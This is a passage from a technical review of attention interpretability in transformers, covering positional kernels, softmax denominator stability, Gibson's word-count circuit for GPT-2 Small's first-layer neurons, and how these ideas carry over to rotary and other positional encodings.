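Differences in attention between texts bear on a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Hassid and colleagues found that some encoders do reasonably well with constant attention patterns, and they suggest that this counts against relying on such explanations. Their results support this for some heads and tasks. If a head has the same pattern in every text, its weights cannot explain why the model treats two texts differently, although the values it moves still can. But on MNLI, using constant patterns removed most of the benefit of attention, so text-specific weights mattered there.

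Maiorca and colleagues partly defend attention as a measure of influence. They compare token shares with the input–output Jacobian, the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to each input token's vector. These derivatives measure how strongly a small change to one input vector would affect the predictions through all paths in the network.

For a single layer, one can see why the two should be related. If the attention weights stay fixed, changing the input vector $x_j$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the head's output at position $i$ by

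$$a_{ij}W_OW_V\,\delta .$$

Replacing $\delta$ with $x_j$ gives a vector of length $a_{ij}|W_Ov_j|$, which is the quantity that marginal attention averages. The match is imperfect because marginal attention considers only one direction of change and adds the lengths of the heads' contributions, even though the contributions could partly cancel. In four trained models, the heads' combined contribution was at most 17% smaller than it would be if the heads wrote in unrelated directions, so systematic cancellation is modest.

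For Qwen2.5-0.5B, token shares and Jacobian influence had an average rank correlation of 0.635 over 85 documents, after removing the effect of position. When the two measures came from different documents, the correlation was 0.02. Leaving out the lengths of the value vectors lowered the correlation from 0.635 to 0.53. This supports the objection of Kobayashi and colleagues, but it also shows that the weights are informative by themselves.

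The Jacobian may also explain why unrelated models attend to the same words. Maiorca and colleagues prove that two models have similar influence profiles if their outputs nearly match on both a text and slightly altered versions of it, and if their Jacobians change slowly with the input. The proof also needs assumptions about how much predictions depend on recent and distant tokens. Among 26 pairs of models that share a tokeniser, those with closer predictions agreed more on which tokens were influential. Within each tokeniser group, they also agreed more on which tokens received attention. The theorem covers only influence, so the link from influence to attention has been observed but not proved.

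Maiorca and colleagues also measured the Jacobian influence of four Mamba models, which have no attention. Their influence profiles agreed with the attention consensus at 0.42 to 0.47, nearly as well as the profile of Qwen2.5-0.5B did (0.50). The shared ranking therefore seems to reflect which words help predict the rest of the text, whatever mechanism the model uses.

A correlation of 0.635 leaves about 60% of the variation in the ranks unexplained, and it comes from one small model. It was computed from totals over every head and many predictions, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular head's attention to a particular word mattered for one answer. The Jacobian describes tiny changes to a token's vector, but replacing a word is a large change, which can alter the attention weights that the derivation holds fixed.

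Changing a head and rerunning the model is a more direct test of its influence. Katzy and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict from the groups of attention patterns alone whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of code correctly. It was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with about 50% for guessing. They then switched off the heads whose patterns had contributed most to these predictions. On the task of predicting line endings, switching off a few heads associated with correct answers increased the number of correct completions, and so did switching off a few associated with wrong ones. The patterns therefore helped predict whether a completion would be correct, but did not show whether a head was helping or hurting.

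## Explaining heads whose softmax denominator is nearly constant

Comparing a head's attention rows across texts shows how much they vary, but not why the head attends where it does. In a transformer's first layer, the parameters can often explain this, because the vector entering a head depends only on the token and its position. The main obstacle is the softmax denominator, which makes every attention weight depend on all the tokens in the context. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, argues that for six of the 12 first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small, the denominator varies little enough to treat as a constant. These heads then compute a weighted word count of the recent text, and the parameters show which neurons respond to its topic, style or dialect.

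### Separating position from content

GPT-2 adds a position vector $r_i$ to the token vector $e_{x_i}$ at position $i$. Without LayerNorm, each key would be the sum of a content part and a position part, because multiplying by the key matrix is linear. LayerNorm divides the combined vector by its length, so the size of the position part depends on the token. For example, if a position vector of length 3 is perpendicular to two token vectors of lengths 3 and 4, the sums have lengths of about 4.2 and 5, and the position part is 18% larger with the shorter token vector.

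To get around this, Gibson first absorbs LayerNorm's learned scale and offset into the neighbouring matrices. With $L_i = |e_{x_i} + r_i|$ and $d = 768$, the length of GPT-2 Small's vectors, the key at position $i$ is $\sqrt d\,W_K(e_{x_i}+r_i)/L_i$. Adding and subtracting the vector of the current position $n$ gives

$$k_i = \sqrt d\, W_K\,\frac{e_{x_i} + r_n}{L_i} + \sqrt d\, W_K\,\frac{r_i - r_n}{L_i}.$$

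This expression is still exact. The approximation replaces $L_i$ in the first fraction with $|e_{x_i}+r_n|$, so that fraction depends only on the token. It replaces $L_i$ in the second fraction with $\sqrt{|r_i|^2 + C^2}$, where $C$ is the midpoint of the range of token-vector lengths, so that fraction depends only on the position.

The replacement in the content part is nearly perfect for nearby tokens, because neighbouring positions have similar vectors. The replacement in the position part is less accurate, because the true length varies by about 20% in either direction from token to token, but the error is still small for nearby tokens because $r_i - r_n$ is small. Both replacements therefore suit the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where most heads attend mainly to the previous 50 tokens. They are also more accurate because token and position vectors are almost perpendicular, with cosine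 similarities below 0.15.

Gibson checked the result on 100 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For the six heads, the total variation distance between the approximate and true attention rows was typically about 0.05, meaning the approximation put about 5% of each row's weight on the wrong tokens.

### Positional kernels and content factors

Once the key is a sum, the score is a sum, and its exponential is a product. Let $c(x)$ be the exponential of the content part of the score, which Gibson calls the content term and which we can call the content factor. Let $p_i$ be the softmax of the position parts alone. This is the positional kernel, the row the head would produce if all tokens in the context were identical. The attention weight is then

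$$a_i = \frac{p_i\, c(x_i)}{D}, \qquad D = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\, c(x_j).$$

For example, if three tokens have kernel values 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and content factors 1, 2 and 1, then $D = 1.3$ and the weights are 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The second token gets more weight than the first because its content factor is twice as large.

$D$ is the ordinary softmax denominator divided by the sum of the exponentiated position scores. That sum doesn't depend on the earlier tokens, so $D$ and the ordinary denominator vary by the same percentage from text to text for a fixed position and current token.

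The first-layer heads have three types of kernel. Local kernels put nearly all their weight on the few nearest tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread it over several dozen, and uniform kernels spread it about equally over the whole context. Most kernels keep their shape as the current position moves, and they depend only weakly on the current token. The six heads in Gibson's analysis (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) all have slowly decaying kernels.

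A head's attention row can vary considerably between texts even when its denominator is nearly constant. If half the tokens have a content factor of 0.5 and half have 1.5, $D$ will be close to 1 in a wide kernel, but the total variation distance between the row and the kernel will be 0.25, so a quarter of the weight still depends on which words the text contains. Averaging the head's rows over many texts would recover the kernel but lose this dependence.

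### An exact split into six terms

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, split the same first-layer scores without any approximation. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to each query and each key. The key bias adds the same amount to every score in a row, so softmax cancels it, but the query bias does not cancel. Write $e_i$ and $r_i$ for the token and position vectors at position $i$, $\ell_i$ for LayerNorm's divisor there, $M$ for the product of the query and key matrices, and $b$ for the query bias after multiplication by the key matrix. Before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

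$$\frac{e_i^\top M e_j + r_i^\top M r_j + r_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M r_j}{\ell_i\,\ell_j} + \frac{b\cdot e_j + b\cdot r_j}{\ell_j}.$$

The disadvantage of the exact formula is that $\ell_j$ depends on both the token and the position, so even the term $b\cdot r_j/\ell_j$, which looks purely positional, changes slightly with the token. The attention weight is therefore not a product of a kernel and a content factor, and there is no simple denominator to hold fixed.

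Kamoda and colleagues used the formula to study detokenization, in which early layers piece together words that the tokeniser has split. Computing the token–token term $e_i^\top M e_j$ doesn't require running any text through the model. In head 7, if the current token is "iens", this term is largest for "sap" (as in "sapiens") and second largest for "Al" (as in "Aliens") among the 50,257 vocabulary entries. For "Jackson", the highest-ranked tokens include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

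To compare heads, they measured how well the token–token term picks out the tokens that often precede the current one in OpenWebText, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88, the highest of the 12, while head 1 scored 0.40 because it favors copies of the current token. Head 6, one of the six in Gibson's word count, came third with 0.79. That result is compatible with a weak dependence on content, because the measure uses only the order of the token scores. A head could rank the right token first with a score just 0.1 above the others, which would raise that token's weight by only about 10%.

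Kamoda and colleagues examined heads 1 and 7 most closely. In both heads, one position term, $b\cdot r_j$, rises almost steadily towards recent positions, much like the distance penalty in ALiBi, while the other, $r_i^\top M r_j$, oscillates. After the softmax, their sum favours nearby tokens and the oscillations almost vanish. At position 500, the attention predicted from these two terms resembled the average attention of head 7 on real text, but not that of head 1. Head 1 attended mainly to the current token because its token–token term outweighs its position terms. A positional kernel therefore predicts a head's attention well only if the content scores vary less than the position scores.

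They also removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the attention rows changed. Removing either of the two terms that multiply a token vector by a position vector changed the rows little. Removing $b\cdot e_j$, which favours some tokens whatever the current token is, changed them more. This term tended to be higher for rare words, and its rank correlation with word frequency was −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1. The proportion of common words in a text can therefore affect a softmax denominator.

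### Why a wide kernel stabilises the denominator

$D$ is a weighted average of content factors, and averages over many tokens vary less than averages over a few. To see how much less, fix the position and current token and treat the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution. Let their content factors have mean $m$ and variance $v$. The variances of independent terms add, and each term has a weight of $p_i$, so

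$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = v \sum_{i<n} p_i^2 .$$

The sum of the squared kernel weights gets smaller as the kernel spreads out. The sum is $1/N$ for a kernel spread evenly over $N$ tokens, and about $1/(2L)$ for one that falls by a factor of $e$ every $L$ tokens. A decay length of 50 tokens therefore gives about as much averaging as an even spread over 100.

The table gives the standard deviation of $D$ as a percentage of its mean. In the middle column, the content factor has a standard deviation of 50% of its mean. In the last column, the content scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the content factor has a standard deviation of 131% of its mean.

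| Kernel | Content factor varies by 50% | Content factor varies by 131% |
|---|---|---|
| Even over 2 tokens | 35% | 93% |
| Even over 50 tokens | 7% | 19% |
| Falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens | 5% | 13% |
| Even over 500 tokens | 2% | 6% |

Weak content dependence matters as much as a wide kernel for keeping the denominator nearly constant. If content scores are normally distributed, a 50% variation in their exponentials corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.47. With a standard deviation of 1, reducing the denominator's variation to 7% takes a kernel that weights about 340 tokens equally.

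The variance also limits how often large deviations can occur. If $D$ is at least $t$ away from its mean with probability $P$, those cases alone contribute at least $Pt^2$ to the variance. This gives Chebyshev's inequality:

$$P\big(|D - \mathbb E D| \ge t\big) \le \frac{v\sum_{i<n} p_i^2}{t^2}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality is often tighter but requires every content factor to lie between two limits $A$ and $B$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the probability that $D$ exceeds its mean by at least $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda t}\,\mathbb E\, e^{\lambda(D-\mathbb E D)}$. Because the tokens are independent, this expectation is a product with one factor per token. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to $e^{\lambda^2 p_i^2 (B-A)^2/8}$, and choosing the best $\lambda$ gives $e^{-2t^2/S}$, where $S = (B-A)^2\sum_{i<n} p_i^2$. The same limit applies to deviations below the mean, so adding the two gives

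$$P\big(|D - \mathbb E D| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-2t^2/S}.$$

Gibson's version omits the factor of 2, so it is correct for deviations in one direction but not for both together. Suppose the kernel covers two tokens equally and each content factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Half the time the two factors match, and $D$ is then 0.5 away from its mean of 1. Without the factor of 2, the upper bound on this probability is 37%, which is too low. The correct bound is 74%. The omission does not affect the argument, because both bounds shrink equally fast as the kernel widens.

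With the same content factors and an even kernel over 50 tokens, the exact probability of a deviation of 20% or more is 0.7%. Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 12.5%, and Hoeffding's gives 3.7%. Hoeffding's bound is no longer the tighter one if even one rare token has a very large content factor. If one token in 10,000 has a content factor of 20, Chebyshev's bound rises only to about 14%, but Hoeffding's exceeds 100%, which makes it useless.

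### Measured denominators

These calculations show that $D$ should stay close to its average for a given token distribution, but not that this average is the same for different texts. If the average were 1 for half of all texts and 2 for the other half, a wide kernel would keep $D$ stable within each text, but no single constant would approximate it well in all of them. The total variance of $D$ is the average variance within a distribution plus the variance of the averages between distributions, and widening the kernel reduces only the first term.

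Gibson therefore measured both, computing $D$ as if the current token were "the" so that positions could be compared. Within a single text, the six heads' denominators were moderately stable once scaled by their average at each position over 1,000 texts. Across 1,000 texts, the denominators at the midpoint of GPT-2's 1,024-token context clustered around a common value, more tightly for some heads than for others.

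The denominators of heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most between texts. These heads weight stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") differently from other words, and texts differ in how many stop words they contain. The evidence for stability is therefore strongest for heads 2, 9 and 10 on ordinary prose, although head 2's denominator was clearly different on a Java program.

### Turning six heads into a word count

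A neuron in the feed-forward network adds up the entries of its input vector, each multiplied by a learned parameter, and applies an activation function to the total. Let $g_h(x)$ be the amount that token $x$ would add to this total through head $h$ if it had all of that head's attention. The six heads together add

$$\sum_h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i^{h}\, c_h(x_i)}{D_h}\, g_h(x_i).$$

At this point the contribution of each token depends on the whole context through the six denominators $D_h$. Gibson removes this dependence by running the model on one ordinary piece of prose, the calibration text, and recording the six values $\bar D_h$. The six kernels are also similar enough to replace with their median, $p_i$. What remains is

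$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \sum_h \frac{c_h(x)\, g_h(x)}{\bar D_h}.$$

Gibson calls this the contextual circuit. Each vocabulary entry has a single number $w(x)$ for each neuron, and the circuit averages these numbers over the recent text. It is a weighted bag of words, in which word order matters only because recent words have larger kernel weights. The circuit is linear in the word counts, unlike the limit for Gaussian tokens, which is linear in the query.

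This formula requires two further approximations. The first is to treat the scale of the feed-forward network's own LayerNorm as fixed, since it depends mostly on the current token and position. The second is to ignore the differences between the position vectors that pass through the value matrix.

For example, a neuron might have a $w$ of 6 for "colour", 4 for "London", −6 for "color" and 0 for all other words. With an even kernel over 50 tokens, a passage containing "colour" twice and "London" once adds $(6+6+4)/50 = 0.32$ to the neuron's total. If the passage spells the word "color" instead, it adds −0.16. Each word has only a small effect, so the neuron gets a strong signal only when many words have a $w$ of the same sign. Gibson compares this to Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each word separately and adds up the scores.

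An error in a head's denominator multiplies everything that head contributes by the same factor. It can give the head too much or too little influence relative to the other five, but it cannot make the head treat "colour" as American. This helps explain why a rough calibration is often good enough to identify what a neuron responds to.

The 5% error in the attention rows is harder to dismiss. If one head produced all the contributions in the example, moving 5% of its weight between the most extreme tokens would change the neuron's total by up to $0.05 \times 12 = 0.6$, which is more than the signal. Gibson derives a bound of this form and argues that it is safe for neurons that collect small contributions from many tokens. This is plausible because errors on different tokens should partly cancel, but confirming that they do requires a direct measurement.

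### Finding neurons from the parameters

The first layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 feed-forward neurons. To find those that respond to context, Gibson ranked the vocabulary by the size of $w(x)$ for each neuron and kept the neuron if the 20th largest value exceeded 5.0. Using the 20th value instead of the largest excludes neurons that react strongly to only a few tokens. Gibson set the threshold to select at least 100 neurons.

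One of them, neuron 704, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Its most positive tokens include "London", "£", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "whilst", and its most negative ones include "favor", "color", "center", "mom", "Texas" and "gotten". The fragment "recogn" counts as Commonwealth evidence, while the whole word "recognize" counts as American. This makes sense if GPT-2's tokeniser has a single token for the American spelling but splits "recognise" into pieces.

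The calibration text did not activate neuron 704. This doesn't matter, because the text supplies only the six denominators, and the word scores come from the parameters. Earlier researchers looked for context-sensitive neurons by running a model over large text collections and finding patterns in the neurons' activity, so they could mistake a peculiarity of the collection for a property of the model. That risk is much smaller with one calibration text. Each experiment took less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

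Other selected neurons respond to the vocabulary of astronomy, cooking, American football, cryptocurrency or legal statutes. The topic labels are less reliable than the word scores. Gibson asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to label each neuron from its 50 highest-scoring tokens, and to leave out neurons with many glitch tokens (odd word fragments) or with inappropriate content. The published list is therefore filtered, and some labels look strained. Neuron 1382 has the label "Medical Symptoms and Conditions", but its top tokens include "famous", "surprising" and "Genius" alongside "headache" and "malaria".

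Lists of extreme tokens can also be misleading because they don't account for frequency. A word with a score of 10 that occurs once in a million tokens affects the neuron far less often than a word with a score of 1 that occurs in every paragraph. Multiplying each score by the word's frequency in different kinds of text would show which words normally drive the neuron.

### How accurate is the word count?

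To test the approximation, Gibson replaced the token at each position in turn with "the" and ran the model. The six heads' true contribution to the neuron at that position is their combined output multiplied by the neuron's input parameters. The contextual circuit predicted this contribution using denominators from a separate calibration text.

On 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the median correlation between the predicted and true contributions was 0.95 across the context-sensitive neurons, and the median fraction of variance left unexplained was 0.14. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 0.10 unexplained if the predictions also had the right scale and average, so part of the error is probably systematic. Gibson finds a small consistent bias for some neurons and has no explanation for it.

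This is strong evidence that the formula captures what the six heads contribute, including the errors from LayerNorm, the shared kernel and the fixed denominators. It is weaker evidence about the neurons' final activity, because a neuron also receives input from the current token and the other six heads, and its activation function may then suppress a small total. Establishing that neuron 704 as a whole detects Commonwealth English would require comparing its activity on many pairs of passages that differ only in spelling.

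Setting all six denominators to 1, or shuffling them between heads, would also show how much the calibration contributes. If the correlation barely changed, it would be better evidence about the word scores and the kernel than about stable denominators.

### Dependent words, unusual texts and other query tokens

Words in real text are not independent draws. A passage about cooking contains many cooking words, and a stop word is more likely in some places than in others. If neighbouring content factors have a correlation of 0.3, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.3 with each further token, the denominator for an even kernel over 50 tokens varies by 9.6%, compared with 7.1% under independence. Averaging therefore still reduces the variation, but by less. Gibson uses independence only to explain why denominators might be stable, then checks their stability on real text. Replacing $\sum p_i^2$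 with a sum that includes the measured correlations would make the variance formula apply to real text.

Topic and genre pose a bigger problem because they change the token distribution of the entire text, so averaging doesn't remove their effect. In Gibson's measurements, programs produced outlying denominators in heads 6 and 8. For neuron 1710, which responds to religious writing, the circuit systematically underestimated the contributions on the Bible, which has an unusual density of stop words. Predictions were better for the astronomy neuron, which was tested on texts with typical stop-word densities.

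If a head's content factor is 2 for stop words and 0.5 for everything else, its average denominator is 1.1 in text with 40% stop words and 0.8 in code with 20% stop words. Using 1.1 for the code would make the head's predicted contributions 27% too small.

One remedy is to calibrate on a text from the same domain, such as a program when studying code. Gibson also suggests sorting texts into clusters with similar denominators and calibrating each cluster separately. A third option is to calculate the denominators for each text instead of fixing them. This does not require running the model, because under the same approximations $D_h$ is a weighted word count in which each word $x$ has score $c_h(x)$. The result would be more accurate but harder to interpret, because each head's contribution would be a ratio of two word counts and a word would no longer have one fixed score per neuron.

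Using "the" as the query token is a limitation that the accuracy figures cannot show, because the test also used "the". It is a sensible default because it occurs in almost every kind of English text. But content factors depend on the query, and a rare name may behave differently, especially in a head that favours copies of the current token. If a copy has a content factor of 20 and all other tokens have 1, one earlier copy among 50 equally weighted tokens raises the denominator from 1 to 1.38. Gibson finds that the positional kernels depend only weakly on the current token, but that finding does not cover the content factors. A straightforward but tedious fix is to substitute many different query tokens into the same calibration text, record a set of denominators for each, and repeat the accuracy test.

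### Later layers

After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other tokens. A word's content factor and value then depend on its context, so a simple word count is no longer possible. But a kernel may still exist. For instance, the attention pattern of the previous-token head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small hardly varies from text to text.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) gives a way to look for the positional part at any layer. It splits the vector at position $t$ in text $c$ into four parts:

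$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is whatever remains.

If we ignore LayerNorm, $\mu$ and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ are the same for every key in a text, so they shift all the scores in a row equally and softmax cancels them. The positional kernel would then come from $\mathrm{pos}_t$ and the content factor from the residual, although $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ could still change the kernel through the query. This algebra holds for any vectors, so it does not show that the split is informative. To find out, one would have to check for each head how much of the attention row the positional part predicts and whether the denominator stays stable across texts.

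Positional information influences attention in GPT-2's later layers. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that in layers 4 to 11, the positional part of the first token's key points strongly in the direction of the query bias, while the positional parts of the other keys tend to point away from it. The first token therefore gets a high score almost regardless of the query. In the first layer, Kamoda and colleagues trace a similar effect to LayerNorm. The first position's vector has an exceptionally high variance, so LayerNorm divides its negative score by a large number, which brings it close to zero and above the scores of its neighbours.

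An attention sink can make a head's softmax denominator more stable by adding a large term that barely changes. Suppose the first token is the same in every text and accounts for 57% of the denominator, which was its average share of attention in GPT-2 Small. If the other 43% varies by 7%, the whole denominator varies by only 3%. The head would then pass a stability test mainly because most of its attention goes to the first token, so it makes sense to measure the variation from the other tokens separately.

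### Models with other positional encodings

The split is easier for some positional encodings than for GPT-2's. ALiBi and Google's T5 models add to each score a number that depends only on the distance between the tokens. Gibson notes that the softmax of these numbers is the positional kernel, and that there is no need to approximate LayerNorm. With a penalty of 0.1 per position, for example, the kernel reduces variation as much as an even average over 20 tokens, so a content factor that varies by 50% gives a denominator that varies by 11%.

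Most newer models use rotary encoding, which doesn't allow such a clean separation. It rotates the entries of queries and keys in pairs, at a different speed for each pair. For a distance $\Delta$ between the query and the key, the score before scaling is

$$\sum_f |q_f|\,|k_f|\cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f),$$

where $\omega_f$ is the rotation speed of pair $f$ and $\phi_f$ is the angle between the query and key before rotation. The problem is $\phi_f$, because it depends on the tokens and also shifts the distance at which the score peaks. Suppose that in a head with one pair, token A scores 1 and token B scores −1 at some distance. Half a rotation further away, A scores −1 and B scores 1. The ratio of their exponentiated scores has gone from 7.4 to 0.14, so no single content factor can describe either token.

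A rotary head still has a kernel in the narrow sense. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, such a head gives uneven attention weights even if all tokens in the context are identical. But the kernel depends on which token is repeated. Gibson warns that a rotary head could even perform different functions at different positions, and a preliminary look at Pythia models did not rule this out.

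*AdaRoPE* (2026) explains that setting some rotation speeds to zero leaves part of each query and key free of position. That part contributes a factor that depends only on content, but the rotated part still mixes content and position. Pythia rotates only a quarter of the entries, so leaving most of them unrotated does not guarantee that content and position separate fully.

*Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoding itself. In its method, PoPE, a token's content determines only the size of each component, and a learned constant replaces $\phi_f$. On a task that requires finding the letter a given number of places from another letter, PoPE reached 95% accuracy, compared with 11% for rotary encoding. On web text, it lowered the perplexity of a model with 774 million parameters from 15.85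 to 15.45. PoPE stops a token's content from shifting a component's preferred distance, but it doesn't fully restore Gibson's product, because the score is a sum of components with different distance curves, and two tokens can still combine those curves in different proportions.

For models that use rotary encoding, *TriAttention* (2026) offers an approximate kernel. In most heads it examined, queries and keys cluster tightly around fixed averages before rotation. Putting the average query and key into the rotary formula gives a predicted score for each distance, which is the same for every text. Across heads in versions of Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged just over 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, so distance explains a substantial part of the variation in these models' scores, but usually not most of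 it.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Qwen3-8B, the length of the average vector was about 98% of the vectors' average length on mathematics, code and chat. Even if all the vectors had the same length, each would typically differ from the average vector by about 20% of that length. When queries and keys are long, differences of that size can change a score by several units, which is enough to make a content factor vary greatly.

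The distance curves are still useful for deciding which stored tokens to keep. *TriAttention* scores each stored key with a distance term and a term based on the lengths of queries and keys. The distance term combines the average query with the stored key, so it keeps the key's own angle instead of splitting the score into separate parts for position and content. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 40.8% with its full cache and 32.9% when TriAttention limited it to 2,048 stored tokens. Without the distance term, it scored 21.2%. R-KV, which relies on attention from recent queries, scored 17.5% at the same limit.

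Like Gibson's circuit, the method needs calibration, but the choice of calibration text made little consistent difference. Calibrating on code instead of reasoning text lowered the AIME 2025 score to 29.2% but raised the AIME 2024 score from 42.1% to 44.2%. However, all tokens in a row share the same softmax denominator, so ranking them does not require it. The results therefore support stable distance preferences in rotary models, but do not show whether any heads have denominators stable enough for a word count.
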